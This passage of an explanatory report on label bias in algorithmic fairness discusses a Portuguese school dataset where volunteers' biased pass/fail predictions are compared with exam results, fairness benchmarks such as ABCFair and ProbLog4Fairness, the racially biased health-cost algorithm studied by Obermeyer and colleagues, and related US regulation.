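| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
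| All | 71% | 27% | 56% | 44% |
| Possible true base rate | 71% | 27% to 41% | 33% to 83% | 17% to 67% |

In dataset 1, the ranges do not overlap, so label bias cannot have produced these data if men and women had equal true base rates. In dataset 2, any common base rate from 33% to 67% is possible, but the data do not show whether label bias occurred or which of these rates is correct. In the worked loan case, a common base rate is also possible, anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

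The same reasoning could apply to the neighbourhood data, where the records label 35% of majority-white communities and 86% of the others "violent". If the records labelled nearly all majority-white communities of some type violent, a base rate shared by both groups could be at most about 35%. If they labelled hardly any of the other communities of some type violent, the shared rate would have to be at least about 86%. If both were true, this simple kind of label bias could not have produced the records from groups with equal base rates.

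The test is hard to use on real data because it requires the exact share of positive labels for every profile, and a profile with only a few people can reach 0% or 100% by chance. Favier and colleagues add that near-certain cases are common in practice, so strict versions of their conditions are unrealistic. A failed test also doesn't show which part of the claim is wrong. The base rates may differ, people may be missing, or the bias may vary with attributes, as it would if police patrolled some districts more heavily than others.

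Dataset 1 is still compatible with another kind of equality, closer to individual fairness, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to deserve a positive label. Women's recorded rate is exactly two-thirds of men's at every level: 0 and 0 for a bachelor's degree, 50% and 75% for a master's, and 67% and 100% for a doctorate. Mislabelling a third of the deserving women would produce this pattern. Their true base rate would then be 41%, still well below the men's 71%, because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. It would therefore be correct to link men and women with the same degree, but wrong to assume equal base rates. Dataset 2 fails this version of the test, because women's recorded rate matches men's for bachelor's degrees and doctorates but is only half as high for master's degrees.

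## School results with a biased and an unbiased label for every pupil

Blum and Stangl proved that a fairness rule can recover correct decisions from biased labels, but real datasets rarely contain the true outcomes needed to check whether this happens. A dataset on Portuguese secondary-school pupils is an exception. It contains each pupil's exam result and another person's prediction of that result, based on a few facts about the pupil. A developer can train a model on the predictions, as if the exam results were unavailable, and then score it against both the predictions and the exam results.

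### Building the two labels

Lenders and Calders (*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, 2022) started from public data on pupils' habits and grades. They treated the exam result as the fair label because every pupil could sit the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job.

According to *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), the dataset has 856 entries, half for boys and half for girls. A pupil may appear twice, once for maths and once for Portuguese. Grades run from 0 to 20, and 10 is a pass. Each of 107 volunteers read profiles of four boys and four girls, ranked the eight by expected performance and guessed their grades. Each profile gave a first name and eight facts about the pupil, such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption.

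Some of the volunteers first saw material that encouraged a stereotype. One group saw three sample pupils: two boys with grades of 5 and 10, and a girl with a grade of 17. Another saw a graph suggesting that risk factors such as frequent absence harm boys' chances more than girls'. A third group saw neither.

Lenders labelled each volunteer's two lowest-ranked pupils as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing, and used the guessed grades to label the other four. The table compares these labels with the exam results.

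| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Labelled "pass" by the volunteers | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Passed, but labelled "fail" | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed, but labelled "pass" | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

The gap in pass rates between girls and boys is 3.5 percentage points in the exam results and 17.8 points in the volunteers' labels. Of these labels, 183 (21%) contradict the exam. The ranking rule made at least 65 of these errors unavoidable, because it fails at least two pupils in every eight, or 214 in total, and only 149 pupils failed the exam.

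### Sex and study habits

A pilot study tested whether sex itself affected the predictions. Participants judged eight fixed profiles, and some participants saw each profile with the pupil's sex swapped. For three of the eight, participants predicted significantly higher grades for the female version. For another profile, participants who had seen the graph predicted about 3 points more for the female version, but the others did not. Profiles of stereotypically good pupils showed no such effect.

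In the full dataset, much of the bias against boys came through their study habits. Of the 272 pupils who studied less than two hours a week, 94 (35%) passed the exam but got the label "fail", compared with 11% of all other pupils. Boys were about twice as likely as girls to study this little. Overall, the share of pupils wrongly labelled "fail" was 12 percentage points higher for boys than for girls, but Lenders's counts imply a difference of only about 7 points between boys and girls in the same study-time category.

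A correction based only on sex would therefore miss some of the pupils the volunteers misjudged. Among girls who studied less than two hours, 32% passed but got the label "fail", close to the 36% among boys who studied as little. A judge who knew that some pupils do well with little study could link these girls to more studious pupils.

### Scoring the same models on both labels

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the dataset to compare methods that make predictions fairer between groups. Their benchmark includes ten methods.

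| Stage | Methods | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data Repairer, Learning Fair Representations | Weaken the connection between people's attributes and their group |
| Before training | Prevalence Sampling | Include more or fewer cases from some groups |
| Before training | Label Flipping | Change some of the training labels |
| During training | Prejudice Remover, Fairret Norm, Fairret KL-projection | Add a penalty for unfair predictions |
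| During training | LAFTR | Penalise internal descriptions that reveal a person's group |
| During training | Exponentiated Gradient | Train repeatedly with different weights on the cases |
| After training | Error Parity | Set a separate cut-off for each group |

Defrance and colleagues trained a small neural network on the volunteers' labels, applied the methods at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the volunteers' labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the exam results. Methods that offered a better trade-off on the volunteers' labels did worse on the exam results. They present these findings in graphs and give no table of accuracies for the school data.

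The pass rates help explain the contrast because, as in the neighbourhood data, passing equal shares of both groups forces errors when their recorded rates differ. When the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least half the gap, which is 8.9% against the volunteers' labels but only 1.8% against the exam results.

A rule that passes every pupil treats boys and girls alike and matches 83% of the exam results, whereas the volunteers' labels match only 79%. A method can therefore seem both fairer and more accurate on the exam results just by making a model more lenient, even if the model has not learned which boys the volunteers misjudged. Measuring AUC would reveal this, because a rule that passes everyone ranks pupils no better than guessing.

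### Why the order of the methods can reverse

For the 673 pupils whose two labels agree, a prediction is right on both or wrong on both. For the other 183, it is right on one and wrong on the other. Let b be the share of these 183 pupils for whom a model's prediction matches the volunteers' label. Then

accuracy on exam results − accuracy on volunteers' labels = 0.214 × (1 − 2b)

A model's accuracy is about 11 points lower on the exam results than on the volunteers' labels if it matches the volunteers for three-quarters of the disputed pupils, and about 11 points higher if it matches them for only a quarter.

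If two models do equally well on the undisputed pupils, the one that is more accurate on one label is less accurate on the other by the same amount. The models rank the same on both labels only if they differ more in accuracy on the undisputed pupils than on the disputed ones. A reversal like the one Defrance and colleagues report is therefore likely when methods differ mainly in how closely they reproduce the volunteers' mistakes.

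An earlier test on the same data found less benefit from fairness methods. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) reported that some methods that did well on the biased labels did not do well on the unbiased ones. In the version that Lenders describes, two methods narrowed the gap in pass rates but made predictions of the exam results less accurate than they were without any intervention. These were "massaging", which changes selected training labels, and Exponentiated Gradient, which Defrance and colleagues also tested. Lenders calls this window dressing, because more boys pass but not necessarily the boys who deserve to.

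The two studies used different models and settings, and Lenders found that Exponentiated Gradient's results depended heavily on the type of model. Lenders also describes the untreated models as the least accurate overall, which is hard to reconcile with the reported losses. The dataset is also small, so if a test set contains a fifth of the pupils, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points before averaging over several splits. Fairness methods can improve both fairness and accuracy on these data, but they are not guaranteed to.

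### Is the trade-off one between fairness and past unfairness?

Cooper and Abrams gave a general reason to distrust trade-offs like the one on the volunteers' labels. If labels record past discrimination, as when American lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, some predictions that differ from the labels are correct. Researchers who then report that fairness lowers accuracy are partly measuring fairness against past unfairness, which Cooper and Abrams call tautological. They add that treating such accuracy as valid favours privileged groups and the status quo.

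In the school data, the volunteers labelled 180 boys "fail", but 105 of them (58%) had passed. Suppose an ordinary model predicts "fail" for all 180, and a fairness rule changes 60 of these predictions, chosen at random, to "pass". Measured against the volunteers' labels, all 60 changes are new errors, so accuracy falls by 7 percentage points. Measured against the exam results, about 35 of these apparent errors are corrections and 25 are real errors, so accuracy rises by about 1 point.

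Now suppose that only 40% of the boys labelled "fail" had passed. The labels would still be biased, and accuracy measured against them would still fall by 7 points. But 24 changes would be correct and 36 wrong, so the fairness rule would also reduce accuracy on the exam results. A rule that picks people at random, as this one does, improves true accuracy only if more than half of those recorded as negative are really positive. A method that can identify the misjudged people can improve it even when that share is smaller.

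Cooper and Abrams are therefore right to the extent that the labels are biased, but a loss of measured accuracy can still be harmful when the labels have some bias. As in the loan example, the measured loss is not enough on its own to determine how biased the labels are, so evidence of discrimination has to come from elsewhere, such as the lending history that Cooper and Abrams cite or, for these pupils, the exam.

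### Modelling the volunteers' mistakes

Cooper and Abrams recommended that researchers model past unfairness explicitly and try to correct for it. They knew of no research on algorithmic fairness that had done so, although Jiang and Nachum had already proposed a mathematical model of label bias in 2019. *ProbLog4Fairness*, published in November 2025, applies Cooper and Abrams's recommendation to the school data.

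A neural network estimates each pupil's chance h of passing the exam. A short program then converts h into the chance that a volunteer would label the pupil "pass":

chance of the label "pass" = h × (1 − n) + (1 − h) × p

Here n is the chance that a volunteer labels a passing pupil "fail", and p is the chance that a volunteer labels a failing pupil "pass". Both depend on the pupil's sex. With the rates in the table above, a boy with an 80% chance of passing the exam has a 57% chance of being labelled "pass", while a girl with the same chance of passing has a 73% chance. Training compares these converted chances with the volunteers' labels, so the network can give the boy and the girl the same score even though the labels favour the girl. After training, the developer discards the conversion and uses h directly.

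In ten runs of five-fold cross-validation, this method predicted the exam results with a higher F1 score than three alternatives: removing sex from the data, massaging the labels, and setting separate cut-offs for boys and girls. It also came close to the true gap in pass rates instead of forcing the gap to zero. When the researchers scored the same models on the volunteers' labels, the alternatives wrongly appeared better.

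The researchers estimated n and p by comparing the volunteers' labels with the exam results, a comparison developers usually cannot make. They calculated that 184 people in the disadvantaged group whose true outcomes are positive are enough to estimate n for that group to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In simulations, small errors in these rates did little harm. A school could therefore use the method if it had exam results for a few hundred pupils, but a lender that has never lent to the people it rejects cannot estimate the rates this way.

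Simpler versions of the program scored even higher on F1. One assumed that volunteers never labelled a failing pupil "pass", and another assumed that they made no mistakes about girls. Both assumptions are false, but only 67 girls and 82 boys failed the exam, so the estimates for failing pupils may have been too unreliable to help. None of these versions allowed the error rates to vary with study time, which was the stronger source of mistakes.

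### Other data with two sets of labels

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the study of image outlines from the loan example, showed that corrupted labels can hide a growing gap between groups or exaggerate a gap. When the researchers expanded half of one group's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points, while the true gap was 1.7.

The same study tests more broadly whether fairness rules improve true accuracy under label bias. The table shows results measured against the clean outlines, with and without a training penalty for unequal predictions between groups. Overlap is the area that the predicted and correct outlines share, as a percentage of the area that either covers.

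| Images | Overlap and group gap, no penalty | Overlap and group gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | 93.1%, 5.5 points | 93.0%, 5.6 points |
| Cells, artificial groups | 91.2%, 4.4 points | 92.0%, 3.4 points |
| Skin lesions, lighter and darker skin | 81.7%, 19.6 points | 79.6%, 13.6 points |

Fairness and accuracy both improved for the cells. For the faces, the penalty made almost no difference, and for the skin lesions it narrowed the gap but lowered overall accuracy. A fairness rule may therefore not help even when the training labels are biased. To help, it has to counteract the particular mistakes in the labels, and a penalty on the total area inside the outlines may do little to correct the position of their edges.

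Most of this corruption was artificial. The researchers edited the face outlines, and for the cells and skin lesions they assigned existing annotation styles to particular groups. The study measures gaps between groups, so it does not show whether similar images received similar treatment.

### Limits of the school data

The volunteers' bias resembles real prejudice more closely than random label changes do, but Lenders and Calders encouraged it. The volunteers came from social media and websites where people exchange survey responses, and they had never taught the pupils. A teacher who knew a pupil's work might make fewer mistakes, or different ones. Each entry has only one volunteer's prediction, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether an error reflects that person's carelessness or a widely shared stereotype.

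The exam results may also be biased. Lenders acknowledges that some pupils could afford private lessons or had more support at home, so an exam can measure performance correctly even when pupils' preparation was unequal. Treating the results as fair depends partly on the assumption that teachers use marking schemes and grade reasonably objectively. If the teachers shared some of the volunteers' stereotypes about boys, both labels would be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would understate the bias. Defrance and colleagues therefore describe the exam results as less biased rather than free of bias.

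Defrance and colleagues measured fairness only between groups, and the program in *ProbLog4Fairness* also corrects by group. This also limits what the results show about individual fairness, because a model can pass equal shares of boys and girls while treating two equally promising pupils differently.

### The missing experiment with pairs

The dataset could show directly whether fairness judgements about pairs of people correct biased labels. Among all pairs of a boy and a girl who both passed the exam, the volunteers' labels differ in 36%. The girl alone has the label "pass" in 26% of pairs, and the boy alone in 10%. Judges who correctly linked such pupils would create many conflicting pairs according to the volunteers' labels, but none according to the exam.

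Researchers could ask a new panel which pupils deserve the same prediction, without showing the panel the exam results or the volunteers' labels. They would then train one model on the volunteers' labels alone and another on the same labels plus the panel's links between pupils, using PFR or the method of Jung and colleagues. If the links lowered accuracy on the volunteers' labels but raised it on the exam results, they would have corrected some of the bias. If they lowered both, the panel would have misjudged the pupils' prospects or cared about something other than passing. Researchers should report AUC as well as accuracy, so that a model cannot succeed just by predicting that more pupils will pass.

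The panel would need information or insight that the volunteers lacked, or its links could reproduce the same stereotypes. The original records include grades from two earlier exams, which could help judges recognise pupils who do well despite studying little. But a model given those grades might predict the final result without any links, so the comparison should also include such a model.

A simpler version needs no new panel. Each volunteer ranked four boys and four girls together, so researchers could split each ranking by sex and link the top boy to the top girl, the second boy to the second girl, and so on, which would produce 428 links. Boys and girls passed at nearly the same rate, so the assumption behind linking equal ranks is more plausible here than it was for the COMPAS defendants. The links would counteract the tendency to place boys below girls, but would keep any mistakes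 about study habits within each sex.

No experiment of either kind appears to have been published. The closest is Lenders's test of "situation testing", which compares the outcomes of each person's most similar neighbours in the two groups. If the girls most like a boy passed much more often than the boys most like him, the method treats his label as suspect. Lenders found its results on the exam labels more promising than those of massaging or Exponentiated Gradient, especially with logistic regression. But the method calculates similarity from the pupils' attributes instead of using a judge's assessments.

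## Health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need

The school experiment checked biased labels against exam results, but nobody used those labels to make decisions. Hospital records allowed a similar check on an algorithm that American health systems were using to allocate extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score was a prediction of each patient's health-care costs, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

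### The algorithm and the patients

The scores helped to decide who entered care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year in the United States. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

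The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. The recorded outcome was therefore spending, and the true outcome was medical need. Unlike the volunteers' labels for the pupils, the spending figures could all be correct and still be a biased measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's score with spending from claims and health data from electronic medical records. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure.

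At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood pressure corresponds to 7.6% higher mortality and the difference in diabetes severity to 30% higher mortality.

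They then simulated a fairer ranking. If a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, the two swapped places, and the swaps continued until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ranking by illness alone would probably produce a share below 46.5%, because very ill White patients just below the cut-off could not move up in the simulation.

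### Accurate about cost, unfair about need

The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same later costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, to lower trust in the health system, and to bias among doctors. Black patients generated less spending on surgery and specialists, but more on emergency visits and dialysis.

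A simple model shows how this gap leads to unequal treatment. Suppose each chronic condition adds *a* dollars to yearly spending, and Black patients cost *g* dollars less at every level of illness. If a Black patient with H_B conditions and a White patient with H_W conditions have the same predicted cost, then

a × H_B − g = a × H_W, so H_B − H_W = g / a

With g = $1,801 and an invented value of $3,000 for a, the Black patient has 0.6 more conditions. More accurate cost predictions do not shrink this difference, because it comes from the spending itself. Leaving out race does not remove it either, since past costs and treatments carry much of the same information.

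A comparison of selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. But they were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. A rule requiring equal selection rates would have cut their share to about 12% and made the unfairness worse.

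### Changing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the model predicted instead of constraining it. They trained three new models in the same way, without using race, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

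| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with predicting total costs, predicting avoidable costs raised the Black share of the top group by 7 percentage points, and predicting chronic conditions raised it by nearly 13. The chronic-conditions model also identified almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model, so a health system that wants to prevent emergencies would have lost little by switching to it.

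The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, keeping the predictors and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) compared the three labels using a metric based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this metric when the label was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed under all three labels.

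### The measured cost of a judgement that two patients are equally ill

Suppose a doctor judges that a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill, but a model predicts that the Black patient will cost $1,801 less. If equally ill patients must get the same prediction and Black patients make up 11.9% of the population, the formula from the loan example gives an increase in squared error of

0.119 × 0.881 × 1,801² ≈ 340,000 squared dollars per patient

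Closing the racial gap would add little to a model's error if spending is hard to predict. For example, if the model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) were $15,000, it would rise to about $15,011.

Judgements that patients are equally ill would reduce accuracy in predicting spending further if they also linked patients whose treatments differ in price for medical reasons. The table above gives a rough idea of how much, because ranking patients by predicted illness has about the largest effect such judgements could have. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total costs, a relative loss of 27%. They also accounted for 14.8% of chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%, a relative gain of 41% that a health system would miss if it checked only spending.

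### A new label or judgements about pairs

In an ideal case, fairness judgements and a new label lead to the same decisions. Suppose judges link all patients who are equally ill, and a model trained on costs must give linked patients the same score. The model then gives each patient the average cost for their level of illness as a score. Because sicker patients cost more on average, the model ranks patients by illness even though its training data included no health label.

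The spending gap would distort these averages slightly. If the Black share of patients rose from 12% at one level of illness to 30% at the next, the average cost at the higher level would be about $324 lower than with a constant share. The higher level would still have the higher average cost if each extra condition added $3,000.

The two remedies require different information. A new label requires a better measure of need for every patient in the training data. The hospital had one because its medical records contained diagnoses and test results, but lenders and courts often lack an equivalent measure.

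Fairness judgements require people who can recognise when patients have equal need. These people need to assess only a sample of patients, because a method such as PFR can extend their judgements to other patients. The judgements are therefore useful when a nurse or doctor can see something the records do not capture, such as whether a patient can manage alone at home. But if experts can reliably rate how ill each patient in the sample is, those ratings could also serve as a new label.

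The hospital's enrolment decisions give some reason to be cautious about relying on doctors. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. However, enrolment also depended on administrative rules, and nobody asked the doctors to compare pairs of patients, a task they might have done better.

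A new label can also correct errors that links leave in place. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data modelled on the hospital's records to convert the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. The converted score had no detectable error on average, but it underpredicted illness for the sickest third of patient records and overpredicted it for the rest.

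Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, where the score underpredicted illness for both races. A racial gap also remained among patients with similar medical characteristics. Links between similar patients could address this gap, but they would not raise scores that are too low for everyone in that third.

### When more data makes decisions worse

A developer with neither a better label nor suitable judges may still be able to improve decisions by removing data. Extra information usually improves predictions of the recorded outcome, but under label bias it can worsen predictions of the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) therefore challenges the common view that extra information can only help a prediction.

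Suppose a model already uses some attributes, X, and a developer is considering another, Z. Both versions of the model predict the recorded outcome as well as their attributes allow. Adding Z then changes the average squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

V − 2C

V measures how much the new predictions vary among people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, again among people with the same X. Adding Z reduces the true error only if C is more than half of V.

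Suppose a group of patients are equally ill today, but half of them had high medical costs last year. A model that ignores past costs scores them all 0.5. A model that uses past costs scores the high spenders 0.6 and the low spenders 0.4, so V is 0.01. If the two halves have the same future need, C is zero and using past costs adds 0.01 to the squared error. If the true needs are 0.55 for the high spenders and 0.45 for the low spenders, using past costs leaves the squared error unchanged. It reduces the error only if the true gap is larger than 0.1.

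If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to the attributes, then C equals V and more information never increases the error. This is why Dutta and colleagues' earlier advice to collect more information works when labels are correct but can fail when they are biased.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past medical costs and demographic details but keeping current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

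The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. Removing data reduced the harm from the biased label, even though both models still predicted cost.

Outside such a test, developers usually cannot calculate C because they do not observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people. Even a sample too small to train a model could show which attributes to leave out. Without such a sample, developers have to make assumptions about how the recorded outcome arose and check whether their choice of attributes depends on those assumptions.

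### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

The number of chronic conditions measures need better than spending does, but it can have the same problem. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Clinicians' judgement and a shortage of resources can influence diagnoses, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026), so recorded differences between groups may not match differences in disease.

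In the hospital data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.3 compared with 4.9), although they were sicker. Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing from the records. If doctors had failed to diagnose a tenth of Black patients' conditions and none of White patients', Black patients' true average at the 97th percentile would be 5.3 conditions instead of 4.8, and the gap between the groups would be 1.5 instead of 1.0. A model trained on recorded diagnoses would then still underestimate Black patients' needs.

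Even under the new label, a doctor could examine two patients and judge them equally ill although one has fewer diagnoses on file. The two patients would then form a conflicting pair, so fairness judgements could still be useful after a developer replaces the cost label.

Test results depend less on a doctor's opinion, but patients need access to care to get tested, and instruments can be biased too. The cardiology review notes that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, differ in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin.

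Avoidable costs may instead overstate the medical need of patients with poor access to routine care. Poor access can lead to more emergency visits, so these patients may have higher avoidable costs than equally ill patients with a regular doctor. Whether this is a bias depends on the programme's purpose. If it exists to prevent emergencies, patients with poor access may be the right people to select.

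Even a perfect measure of illness would not be enough to decide who should get a place. Jacobs and Wallach describe the aim of these programmes as finding the patients who will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some very ill patients may already receive all the care that could help them, while a less ill patient might gain more from a nurse's attention. Measuring this benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

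### What health systems and regulators have done

Obermeyer and colleagues planned to keep working with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version of the algorithm. They also offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM, the health-care foundation that funded the study.

California has gone further by addressing the issue in law. Its Welfare and Institutions Code requires algorithms that assess risk among members of Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes, to counter racial and other biases. They must do this by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors "beyond cost and historical utilization".

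The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has built its own algorithm, Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST), which assigns a risk level to every Medi-Cal member each month. DHCS's *RSST At A Glance* lists the algorithm's targets as poor health outcomes, underuse of needed care and social risks. Low use of care can therefore raise a person's risk level, whereas in a cost-based score it makes the person look healthier. The algorithm still has to identify the care a person needed, which is difficult if nobody has diagnosed their illness. Health plans have to use the approach in full from 1 January 2027, according to DHCS's *About RSST*.

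The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits American health plans, also restricts the use of costs. It requires plans to sort members into groups for targeted help, and methods that use only cost information do not meet this requirement, according to DHCS's *NCQA Population Health Management Requirements*. The requirement may not exclude the kind of algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that algorithm used diagnoses and medications to predict costs. A rule aimed at this bias would have to cover the outcome a model predicts as well as the data it uses.

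*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, advises dataset creators to document how they produced each label and to highlight labels at high risk of bias. It gives health-care cost as an example of a stand-in for need.

Ordinary quality checks may miss such a label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed a conventional validity test, because costs are reliable and well measured.

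Federal rules are broader. In 2024, the US health department banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programmes covered by Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Fierce Healthcare reported that these tools include those used to predict risk and allocate resources, so the rule appears to cover scores for care-management programmes. Health-care organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned that staff reorganisation and changing priorities had made future enforcement uncertain.

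In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on decision tools among the parts struck down, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.
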